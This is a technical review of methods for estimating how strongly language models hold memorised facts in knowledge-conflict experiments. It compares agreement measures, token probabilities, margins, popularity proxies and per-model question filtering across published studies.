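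Sampling answers to a single wording is simpler because researchers don't have to write or check paraphrases. But the result depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At temperature 0, almost every question would look perfectly remembered. A single wording can also hide an unstable memory. If researchers had sampled LLaMA2-7B only with the wording that produced "Brandy Clark", it might have given that name every time.

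It is less clear how much the wording matters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using questions close to the original text and more natural rewordings, and found no significant difference in accuracy in 104 comparisons. However, a model can have the same accuracy under two wordings while getting different facts right under each. In conflict tests, Fouilhé and colleagues found that phrasing alone could shift reliance on memory by tens of percentage points. It is therefore safer to measure memory strength with wordings similar to those in the conflict test.

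Calderon and colleagues measure knowledge by accuracy. They collect eight answers to each question and calculate the share of correct answers among those that are clearly correct or incorrect. They count a fact as known if this share is above one half for all four questions about it. Two of the questions follow the order of the source text, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

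S(Q) measures how consistent a model's answers are, regardless of whether they are correct. If one model gives the same wrong answer eight times and another gives eight different wrong answers, both have an accuracy of zero, but under S(Q) the first has the strongest possible memory and the second the weakest.

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, use a coarser scale to choose questions for testing AI agents, which are models that can search the web and use other tools. Each model answers a question once in free form and once by choosing from a list. The result is one of four levels:

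- Level 0: the model gives no answer in either format.
- Level 1: it answers only the free-form question.
- Level 2: its two answers disagree, or its free-form answer isn't on the list.
- Level 3: it gives the same answer in both formats, and the answer is on the list.

Sun and colleagues kept only level 3 questions, because at lower levels it is unclear which answer the agent would start from. GPT-5 reached level 3 on 50 of 100 questions, Qwen3.5-27B on 28 and Qwen3.5-9B on 22. The method needs only two replies per question, but it doesn't test whether the agent would repeat a level 3 answer in a third reply.

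Factors other than memory also affect the lower levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at level 0 on all 500 of its questions, yet it gave closed-book answers to 648 of 694 questions in MoNaCo, a benchmark of complex questions that draw on many documents. It probably declined to answer the 500 questions or replied in a form that the procedure didn't recognise. Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B, a small model from Nvidia, was at level 1 on 91% of its questions, possibly because it had trouble with the multiple-choice format.

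### Models can be consistently wrong

The main objection to all the agreement measures is that a model can be consistent without knowing the answer. Sun and colleagues asked models for closed-book answers to BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions designed to require web search, and then asked each model whether it stood by its answers. GPT-5 answered 1,223 questions but stood by only 58 answers, of which 7 were correct. Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B stood by 955, of which 15 were correct. By this measure, the smaller model had far more firm beliefs, but almost all of them were false.

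Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters on questions about science and trivia. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models grow, S(Q) therefore counts a larger share of their remaining errors as strong memory.

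Tan and colleagues also tested whether semantic entropy can tell wrong answers from right ones. Their measure, AUROC, is 1 if every wrong answer has higher entropy than every right one, and 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance. Across four models and two datasets, AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The low scores for self-consistent errors follow largely from the definition, since answers that all agree have almost no entropy. But anyone who uses agreement to find out what a model knows will count these errors as knowledge.

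These errors mostly differ between models. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. A list of questions that one model consistently gets wrong will therefore be a poor guide to another model's errors, so each model's beliefs have to be measured separately.

Post-training can increase consistency without adding knowledge. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors with at least 95% confidence. For Qwen3-8B, the number of these errors rose from 50 to 1,768, while accuracy fell from 45.9% to 37.9%. When sampled ten more times on the questions behind these errors, the tuned models repeated their wrong answer every time in 68.4% of cases. The AUROC of semantic entropy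 was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones.

Similarly, reasoning before answering can raise S(Q) whether the answer is right or wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions without a fixed list of options, the models gave 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason also gave correct answers more consistently when they reasoned.

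The same value of S(Q) may thus mean different things for a base model and a tuned one, or with reasoning on and off. If tuning made a model repeat its guesses without making them harder to override with evidence, many weakly held answers would be grouped with its strongest memories, and the model would seem to abandon strong memories unusually often. At a minimum, researchers should measure memory strength with the same version of the model and the same reasoning setting that they use in the conflict test.

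Some consistent answers may not be memories. A model that names the most famous author whenever it hasn't learned who wrote a book will give the same name for all seven paraphrases. In multiple-choice tests, it may tend to pick the option in one position. Ding shuffled the options on GPQA and found that part of the models' apparent confidence came from the position of the options.

### Models can know more than they say

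The opposite error is also possible, because a model may fail to produce a fact it has learned. Calderon and colleagues separate storing a fact from recalling it. To test storage, they show the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact and ask it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they ask questions without that text. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by the storage test, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. With reasoning switched on, models trained to reason recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without it.

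In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for unstated knowledge in the internal activity of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and added the correct answer if it hadn't appeared. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. They measured knowledge by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. On average, the classifier scored 40% higher than the best method based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so measures based on output may underestimate some models much more than others.

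When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma-2-9B would have answered "BMW" about 76% of the time, probably because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The correct answer, "Volvo Buses", didn't appear in any of the 1,000 samples, yet the classifier ranked it first. On about 7% of the study's questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one. But recognising a correct answer is easier than producing it, so this doesn't show that the model could have used the fact.

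*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a simpler test that doesn't require a classifier. It gives the model only the first token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answer and checks whether the model can complete the rest. For comparison, it also gives the model the beginnings of wrong answers of the same type that were equally likely beforehand.

Unstated knowledge could affect a conflict test because the passage may help the model recall it. For example, a false passage about the early career of Oasis might contain enough detail for a model to recall the true location of the first gig, which it couldn't recall from the question alone. The options in a multiple-choice test could have the same effect. S(Q) would then underestimate the strength of the memory that conflicts with the passage. None of these studies tested whether this happens with conflicting passages.

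### When a firm false belief counts

Whether these errors matter depends on what researchers want to measure. In a conflict test, the passage has to displace the model's existing answer, which can be an obstacle even if it is false. For example, a passage saying that Scania made the Volvo B58 has to displace Gemma-2-9B's answer, "BMW". If researchers used accuracy to measure memory strength, they would group this question with those for which the model has no consistent answer. Any failure to switch to "Scania" would then look like a general tendency not to follow evidence. Agreement is therefore the better measure for conflict tests.

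Whether the memory is correct matters again when the passage is true, because a model with a firm false memory then has to change its answer, while one with a firm true memory and the same S(Q) does not. Sun and colleagues look for firm false beliefs when they test agents on research tasks, because the agent then has to abandon its belief to answer correctly.

It is less certain that a firm false belief resists evidence as strongly as a firm true one. Li and colleagues' strength groups contain both, so their results can't show whether the two differ. Sun and colleagues offer a partial comparison. On BrowseComp, a GPT-5 agent correctly answered 29.4% of the questions on which it started with a firm false belief, and 28.3% of the control questions, nearly all of which were ones where it had no firm belief. The false beliefs don't seem to have lowered its accuracy. But it had firm false beliefs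 on only 51 questions, those questions may have been easier than the controls, and the agent could search for more evidence instead of relying on a single passage.

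## What do token probabilities and popularity reveal about memory strength?

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so researchers can estimate memory strength from one closed-book answer instead of seven. They can also estimate it from the popularity of a fact's subject, without running the model at all. They assume that a model remembers a fact better if more people read or write about its subject.

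### Scoring one answer

A model writes its answer token by token, and the probability of each token depends on the question and on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. It shrinks with every token, so long answers would look weakly remembered merely because they are long. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean instead, which for an answer of n tokens is

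P = (p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n)^(1/n)

For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.60.

Averaging can hide a model's uncertainty about the one token that decides the answer. Suppose a model gives the first token of "Demis Hassabis" a probability of 0.3 and each of the next two 0.99, because few other names continue that way. It would produce this name about 30% of the time, but P is 0.66. The probability of the first token alone would be more accurate here, but it's useless if the rival answer begins with the same token. Probability is also split between equivalent answers, such as "1912" and "April 1912", so the probability of either one understates the strength of the belief.

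P also leaves out the answer that the passage supports. The margin includes it:

M = log P(memory answer) − log P(rival answer)

Both probabilities in the margin come from the closed-book prompt. Suppose a model gives 23 episodes of *Chicago Fire* a probability of 0.6 and 15 episodes a probability of 0.3. The margin is then log 2, or about 0.7. If 15 has a probability of only 0.001, the margin is log 600, or about 6.4. The memory answer is equally probable in both cases, but a passage stating 15 must shift the probabilities much further in the second case to change the model's answer. The margin depends on both answers, so it changes when researchers pick a different false answer.

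### Which models expose their probabilities

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute the probability of any answer, including one the model would never write. With closed models, users get only the probabilities that the developer's interface returns, and for several recent models it returns none.

- **Google:** In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reported that token probabilities worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on newer models. The reply was that this is intended and that the 3.x models no longer return them.
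- **Anthropic:** Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the request for token probabilities as ignored.
- **OpenAI:** According to a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, those two models return probabilities when reasoning is off, but not for reasoning output. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a tester got them from GPT-5.4 but had errors with GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI's *model guidance* states that users can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Sol, so that model probably doesn't return them either.

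Even where OpenAI's interface works, it returns scores only for the text the model wrote and a limited number of alternatives at each position (the tester asked for 20). A rival answer outside that list has no score, so researchers often can't compute the margin.

### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), the best-known study of token probabilities in conflict tests, tested six models on 1,294 questions in six domains: drug dosages, news, sports records, dates, names and locations. GPT-4o wrote the questions from web pages, and each question came with the text containing its answer.

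The researchers then distorted the answer in the text by different amounts. They multiplied dosages, records and numbers in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They distorted names and places at three levels, so "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene" (slight), "Bilgorn Grevalle" (significant) or "Blob Lawnface" (comical). In the standard prompt, they told the model to use the retrieved context to answer the question.

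Unlike Li and colleagues, they scored replies against the truth, and defined two kinds of error:

Prior bias = Pr(reply is wrong | document is right, closed-book answer is wrong)

Context bias = Pr(reply is wrong | document is wrong, closed-book answer is right)

"Prior" means the closed-book answer. Prior bias is meant to capture cases where a model sticks to a false memory, and context bias cases where it gives up a true memory for a false document. As written, both formulas also count wrong replies that match neither source, but the results list those replies separately, as the table shows in percent.

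| Model | Only memory right: follows document | Only memory right: keeps memory | Only memory right: neither | Only document right: keeps memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 16.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 4.1 |

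The paper's summary figures for the two biases are half as large (15.7% context bias for Claude Opus, for example), apparently because their denominator is larger.

All six models rarely kept a wrong answer from memory when the document was right, but they differed widely in how often they followed a false document. Llama 3 followed false documents less often than GPT-4o, but only because many of its replies matched neither the document nor its memory. Among replies that matched one or the other, Llama 3 followed the document 72% of the time and GPT-4o 65%. For each model, the first three columns include only the questions it answered correctly from memory, so these rates cover different questions for each model.

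Models followed the document less often the further its answer was from their own. For example, GPT-4o's closed-book answer for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 20 mg (the true figure is 30 mg). It adopted 45 mg from a distorted document but kept 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. The closed-book answer and its probability were the same each time, so P can't explain the difference. A margin might explain it, if GPT-4o gave 45 a higher probability than the other three values before seeing a document.

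Three of the models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, provided token probabilities. Wu and colleagues sorted the closed-book answers into ten bins by probability and calculated each bin's context preference rate, the share of replies that agreed with the document. In all six domains, the rate fell as the probability rose. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so the model followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often for each 10-point increase in the probability of the closed-book answer. Dates had one of the steeper slopes and news one of the flatter ones.

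The slope depends partly on the instruction. When told to use its reasonable judgement, GPT-4 followed the document less often than when told to rely on the document alone, and the rate fell more steeply as token probability rose. The number of documents also had an effect. GPT-4o dropped a correct answer from memory 58% of the time when given only the distorted document, and 38% of the time when four related documents were added.

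### The same probability can mean different things

ClashEval's appendix gives the mean probability of each model's closed-book answers and the share that were correct. The table shows the accuracy in brackets.

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 0.82 (58%) | 0.73 (45%) | 0.79 (32%) |
| News | 0.47 (9%) | 0.23 (6%) | 0.61 (7%) |
| Sports records | 0.50 (63%) | 0.58 (59%) | 0.76 (38%) |
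| All six domains | 0.68 (47%) | 0.57 (34%) | 0.73 (23%) |

Llama 3 assigned its answers a higher average probability than GPT-4o did but was right half as often. If researchers classified every answer with a probability above 0.7 as strong memory, they would include many of Llama 3's wrong answers.

Some of those answers may be firm false memories, which do belong there, so the news questions are better evidence. Wu and colleagues included them as questions that models can't properly answer without the article, and all three models got fewer than one in ten right. The models had little to remember, yet the mean probability was 0.23 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for Llama 3. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in how the models spread their probabilities rather than in what they have stored.

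Researchers can try to put models on a common scale by calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities until they match its accuracy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this for four models on multiple-choice questions. They divided each model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, by a constant called the scaling temperature. More overconfident models need a higher constant. The best value was 4.1 for GPT-4o, 4.9 for Qwen 80B, 5.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 29.3 for DeepSeek. In a choice between two options, a raw probability of 99% would shrink to 75% with GPT-4o's constant and to 54% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek also wrote longer replies and sampled them with some randomness, which may partly explain its higher constant.

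For a conflict test, it would make more sense to calibrate each model's probabilities to how often it repeats an answer than to how often that answer is correct. Calibrating to accuracy would also lower the scores of firm false memories.

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that token probabilities were more informative for some of the three model families it tested than for others. The pattern seemed to follow how developers post-trained the models, but three families are too few to establish the cause.

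The probability of an answer can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. Kim and Kang took answers that five open models had already given and computed the probabilities of the same answers after two different prompts. The mean probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The ranking of the answers changed too. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.57 to 0.76, which rescaling the probabilities could not have caused. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction, and the position of the label "Answer:" hardly mattered.

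This complicates the use of the margin, because the memory answer has an advantage in the prompt that produced it. When Kim and Kang scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, the score dropped by 0.46 on average in that prompt but by only 0.05 after the bare question. A rival answer would probably show a similar difference. Researchers who compare margins across models therefore need to use the same prompt for every model and report it in full, including the chat template (the formatting that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins).

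### Ranking the answers within each model

Another option is to use only the order of the probabilities, not their size, as Wu and colleagues did to improve accuracy. They first compared the probability of a model's closed-book answer with that of its document-based answer and kept the more probable one. This worked only moderately well, because document-based answers nearly always had high probabilities. They then replaced each probability with its percentile among the same model's scores for the same kind of answer. Accuracy rose from 61.5% without any correction to 75.4% for GPT-4o, and from 50.0% to 64.9% for Llama 3. The models adopted false documents less than half as often, but they also rejected more true ones, with prior bias rising fourfold for GPT-4o and ninefold for Llama 3.

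Grouping questions by percentile of memory strength removes differences in scale between models, but it also removes differences in how much the models know. Suppose two models each follow the context 60% of the time when it contradicts a firm memory and 95% of the time otherwise. Model A has firm memories for 90% of the questions and model B for 10%. The table shows how often each model follows the context when its questions are ranked by memory strength and split into quarters.

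| Quarter of the model's questions | A follows context | B follows context |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest memory | 74% | 95% |
| Second | 60% | 95% |
| Third | 60% | 95% |
| Strongest memory | 60% | 81% |
| All questions | 63.5% | 91.5% |

B still leads by 28 points, although the models have the same underlying tendency to follow evidence. Most answers in B's strongest quarter are not firmly held, while most answers in A's weakest quarter are. Standardisation can't correct this either, because every model has exactly 25% of its questions in each quarter, so averaging the quarters with equal weights gives the overall rate again.

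Ranking is still useful for studying one model at a time. It can show whether the model follows context less often as its memory gets stronger, even if its probabilities aren't calibrated. Ranking doesn't remove the effect of the prompt, because the prompt also changes the order.

### Popularity measures

Popularity measures estimate how often a fact appeared in a model's training data without querying the model. Researchers use them because they usually can't search the training data. The most common measure is monthly views of the Wikipedia pages about the people or things in a question, which PopQA includes for all its questions. Word frequency, which is how often a name occurs in a large collection of text, serves the same purpose. Both describe the subject more than the fact, so an obscure detail about a famous person gets a high score. Where the training data is public, researchers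 can count how often the subject and the answer occur together, which better estimates how often the fact itself appeared.

Page views and word frequency have a basic flaw for comparing models, because they give each question the same value for every model, even when one model knows who wrote a book and another doesn't. If researchers group questions by page views, models that answer the same questions have the same share of them in each group. Standardisation then leaves the overall rates unchanged, as it does with percentiles, and a regression on page views has much the same limit. Popularity can correct only for differences in which questions each model answered, for example if researchers dropped the ones that a model declined to answer closed-book.

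Counts in training data can differ between models, but they don't reliably show how well a model remembers a fact. Pythia models of every size trained on the same text, so their counts are identical, yet only the larger ones could recall any book authors in tests by Fouilhé and colleagues.

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* points out that token probability is a property of the model's output, not of the question. An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues shows how much this distinction can matter. They gave models 1,000 four-option questions and recorded the calibrated probability of the chosen option, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. They compared that probability, as a predictor of abstention, with question difficulty, which they measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly in 20 runs with the options shuffled.

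GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence predicted which questions it abstained on much better than their difficulty did, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 against 0.019. (Pseudo-R² is 0 for a useless predictor and close to 1 for a nearly perfect one.) An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. For the other three models, difficulty alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.01 to 0.03, and adding the model's confidence raised this to between 0.08 and 0.14.

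The researchers also measured difficulty separately for Gemma 3 27B, and its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at only 0.44. One model's difficulty scores are therefore a poor guide to another's, and page views are probably a worse one. But the experiment included no passages, so it doesn't show that confidence predicts resistance to evidence equally well.

### Popularity, entropy and changing facts

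*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested several predictors on the same conflict questions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) lists it as one of only two notable studies of conflicts within a model's own memory. The DYNAMICQA dataset has 5,689 questions of three kinds. The answers to static questions have never changed on Wikidata, the database of facts linked to Wikipedia. The answers to temporal questions have changed more than once, with up to 23 edits. Disputable questions come from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors kept reversing each other's changes.

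Three 7-billion-parameter models received one passage with the original answer and another with a replacement. All three switched to the passage's answer most often on static questions. For Llama 2, the rate was 78% on static questions, 61% on temporal ones and 64% on disputable ones.

They then looked for what predicted how much a passage affected answers to the temporal questions. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities in ten answers written with the passage and ten written without it. The table gives the correlations for Llama 2.

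| Predictor | Correlation with the passage's effect |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy without the passage | 0.003 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.10 |
| Number of edits to the fact | −0.27 |

Passages had slightly more effect on popular subjects, whereas they should have had less if page views indicated firm memory. The number of edits was the best single predictor, but it explained only about 7% of the variation. Like page views, it also has the flaw of being the same for all models. A regression combining these predictors explained 14% of the variation, and the number of edits was again the strongest.

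The zero correlation for semantic entropy is weak evidence against agreement measures, although it seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that models resisted evidence more when their answers were more consistent. The two measures are calculated differently. Entropy computed by counting ten answers can't exceed log 10, or about 2.3, whereas the closed-book averages in DYNAMICQA lie between 10 and 19. Marjanović and colleagues' formula averages the negative log probabilities of whole answers, so its values grow with the length of the answers. The models also answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly without a passage, so they may have had few firm memories to detect.

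The same study comes closest to testing the margin. The researchers measured the probability the model gave the passage's answer before it saw the passage. This probability was lower for temporal and disputable questions than for static ones, and models were also less likely to adopt the passage's answer on those questions. This fits the idea that a model is less likely to accept a rival answer if it assigns that answer a low probability. However, the groups of questions also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't combine the rival's probability with that of the memory answer.

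### Choosing an estimator

Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence in words, which works with any closed model. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten levels, from "no chance" to "almost certain". Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43. But adding either measure to the other improved predictions of when the model would abstain, so neither captures everything that affects its behaviour. Kim and Kang found that when a model answered wrongly, it stated about as much confidence in its answer as in the correct one. Stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, though this matters less in a conflict test.

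| Estimator | Separate value for each model? | Includes the rival answer? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across rewordings | Yes | No | Several answers per question |
| Probability of the closed-book answer | Yes, but scales differ | No | Token probabilities |
| Margin over the rival | Yes, but scales differ | Yes | In practice, the model's weights |
| Percentile within the model | Yes, but only the order | Depends on what is ranked | Any of the scores above |
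| Stated confidence | Yes, but scales differ | No | One more question |
| Page views or word frequency | No | No | Nothing from the model |

For open-weight models, the margin is the most informative measure because it takes into account both the model's original answer and the answer the passage supports. Researchers should compute it using the conflict test's prompt with the passage removed. Margins are still on different scales in different models, so the measure works best alongside agreement across rewordings. Agreement can sort questions from different models into roughly comparable groups. It can't distinguish between questions that a model answers the same way every time, but the margin can rank those questions within a single model.

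For most current closed models, agreement across repeated answers is the only practical basis for strength groups, with stated confidence as a check. Measuring agreement takes more calls than reading a token probability, and Anthropic's interface returns only one answer per request. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, so a comparison that includes them should sample every model at 1. A comparison that mixes open and closed models also needs to use agreement for all of them, so that the estimator is the same. Page views are better suited to making sure, before any model is run, that a test covers both famous and obscure subjects.

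## Can the questions be chosen so that every model starts level?

Researchers can also try to control for memory before the test by choosing which questions to include. They can build a separate test set for each model from questions it already has an answer to, or give every model the same questions, using only those that all of them can answer closed-book. Both designs remove questions where a model has no remembered answer that the passage could contradict, but neither makes the remaining memories equally strong.

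### A separate test set for each model

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) starts with about 13,700 questions that have at least two published answers, each with its own passage. One question asks what most residents of the village of Kodimunai do for a living. One passage gives fishing, and the other lists fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. The researchers show the model the question with one answer at a time and ask, in several wordings, for a yes or no on whether that answer is correct. They keep the question only if the model always accepts one answer and rejects the other. The accepted answer becomes the model's memory answer.

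The resulting test sets differ hugely in size.

| Model | Questions kept | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 177 | 1% |
| OLMo2-13B | 456 | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2,893 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,250 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,217 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7,250 | 53% |

Each question comes with a passage that agrees with the model, a plausible one that supports the rival answer, and an implausible one that GPT-4o wrote. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, the plausible passage might blame the gravity of Mars and the implausible one a dance party. The researchers use these passages in five tasks:

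- **Copying:** the model copies out the sentence that answers the question.
- **Context only:** it answers from the passage and ignores what it knows.
- **Memory only:** it ignores the passage and answers from what it knows.
- **Both sources:** it gives its own answer and the passage's.
- **Two passages:** it reads one passage that agrees with it and one that doesn't, and reports both answers.

Contradiction made little difference to copying, but in the context-only task every model was less accurate when the passage contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. The paper calls this the largest gap among the six models, but it reports a larger one for Qwen2.5-14B, which fell from 87.4% to 41.6%.

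Besides using its memory when told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 also relied on the passage when told to use only its memory. In the memory-only task, its accuracy was 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with implausible contradicting ones and 33.7% with plausible contradicting ones. Giving both answers was harder still. When a single plausible passage contradicted what they remembered, the five open models named exactly the two correct options on at most 2.1% of questions. With two passages, all six models scored higher when the contradicting one was implausible.

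Some of these gaps may depend on the prompt. In the main results, Mistral-7B did much worse in the context-only task with plausible contradicting passages (28.5%) than with agreeing ones (65.3%). In a separate experiment on the wording of the instructions, it did better with the contradicting passages (57.5% against 44.8%).

Separate test sets are good for comparing a model with itself on one set of questions, as most of these findings do, but they make it harder to compare models. OLMo2-7B's set has only 177 questions, so its rates have a standard error of up to 4 points, compared with 0.6 for GPT-5.2. More importantly, most of the questions in GPT-5.2's set are missing from OLMo2-7B's, so a difference in scores could come from the questions.

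### Knowledge or a habit of saying yes?

Language models tend to agree with what users say, and Sun, Bai and Dredze note that larger and instruction-tuned models do so more. Their yes-or-no filter doesn't reward this tendency, because a model that answers yes to everything accepts both rival answers and is left with no questions. A model that answers no to everything is also left with none. A small test set may therefore reflect a tendency to give the same reply to most questions rather than limited knowledge. This could explain much of OLMo2-7B's very low yield, but the published counts don't separate questions on which a model accepted both answers from those on which it rejected both.

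Asking in several wordings also removes most random replies. With one wording, a model that answered yes or no at random would accept exactly one of the two answers half the time. With three wordings, it would accept the same answer and reject the other every time on only about 3% of questions. However, a model can be consistent for reasons other than knowledge, for example if it always accepts the more detailed answer.

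The filter seems to measure more than knowledge. It kept almost 2,000 more questions for Qwen2.5-7B than for Qwen2.5-14B, and the smaller model is unlikely to know more. Some questions have two defensible answers, such as whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. A well-informed model might accept both answers, and the filter would then drop the question for that model.

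The clearest sign is that models often didn't choose the answers they had accepted. In the memory-only task, OLMo2-7B chose its supposed memory answer on 55.7% of questions and Mistral-7B on 62.6%, even when the passage agreed with it. Some of these failures may come from the change to multiple choice, but an answer chosen this unreliably is a poor baseline for measuring how often evidence changes a model's choice.

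Sun, Bai and Dredze therefore repeated the analysis using only questions that a model had answered correctly with the agreeing passage. This introduces selection bias, because a model's score on questions chosen for its success will be higher than it would be in a fresh test. Accuracy with agreeing passages becomes 100% by construction, so accuracy with any other passage can only be the same or lower. OLMo2-7B's gap between agreeing and implausible passages in the context-only task grew from 1.7 points to 21.9. Chance differences between the model's replies would have produced a gap even if the two kinds of passage had been equally easy. Asking the selected questions again with a reworded agreeing passage would give a fairer baseline.

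A looser filter can favor agreeable models. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun and colleagues ask a model whether it stands by its closed-book answer. One "yes" is enough to pass, and the model never has to reject a rival answer. This may partly explain why Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B stood by so many more answers than GPT-5.

### Questions that the model gets wrong

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, built a separate test set for each model from its own mistakes. The model first answers without the passage, and the researchers drop every question it gets right. A natural language inference model then filters out wrong answers that the passage doesn't contradict, such as ones that are too broad. The tested model answers the remaining questions again, this time with the unaltered passage.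 For example, a model that answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 gets a passage in which the disease is cholera.

This is closer to how people use retrieval, because the passage is true and the model needs correcting. But it reverses the relation between knowledge and test set size, so the more a model knows, the fewer questions are left to test it on. The table shows the results for TriviaQA, a set of 7,785 trivia questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

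| Model | Questions kept | Repeated its wrong answer | Number repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2,555 | 3.4% | 87 |
| Mistral-7B | 2,119 | 3.3% | 70 |
| Llama2-70B | 1,357 | 4.0% | 54 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1,185 | 6.2% | 73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 766 | 12.0% | 92 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama2-7B started with the same 7,785 questions and repeated about the same number of wrong answers, but GPT-3.5's rate of repeating them was three and a half times as high. This is mainly because GPT-3.5's test set left out most of the questions that Llama2-7B got wrong and then corrected, since GPT-3.5 had answered them correctly at the start.

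The questions that remain for a strong model are also unusual because some have mistakes in the answer key. Kortukov and colleagues checked 100 cases in which Mixtral changed its answer to a Natural Questions item but was still marked wrong. In 13 the answer key was wrong, and in 10 the model had given another acceptable answer. A question like this stays in a model's test set even if the model learns the correct answer, because that answer is marked wrong. If TriviaQA had 80 such questions, they would make up 3% of Llama2-7B's set but 10% of GPT-3.5's. A model that rightly repeated its answers to them would appear not to follow the evidence. The researchers didn't check repeated answers in the same way, so it isn't clear how much of the difference these questions explain.

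Strong models also make mistakes that are closer to the truth. One passage says that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. If a model wrongly names Beyoncé as the headliner, its answer appears in the passage. Models repeated a wrong answer more often when the passage mentioned it, by 21.4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA. Passages that mentioned the model's wrong answer made up a larger share of Mixtral's test set than of Llama2-7B's in five of the study's six datasets, including Natural Questions, where the shares were 12% and 9%.

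Another bias works in the opposite direction. A model that recalls a fact four times out of five will sometimes fail the one closed-book attempt that decides whether the question enters its set. It will then easily "correct" itself when given the passage, and will seem to follow evidence more readily than it does. Researchers could detect this by asking the selected questions again without the passage.

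The filter makes the ranking of the models unreliable, but the study still supports the conclusion that all five rarely repeated a wrong answer after reading a true passage. Averaged over the six datasets, Llama2-7B did so 1.6% of the time, Mixtral 2.2% and GPT-3.5 3.5%.

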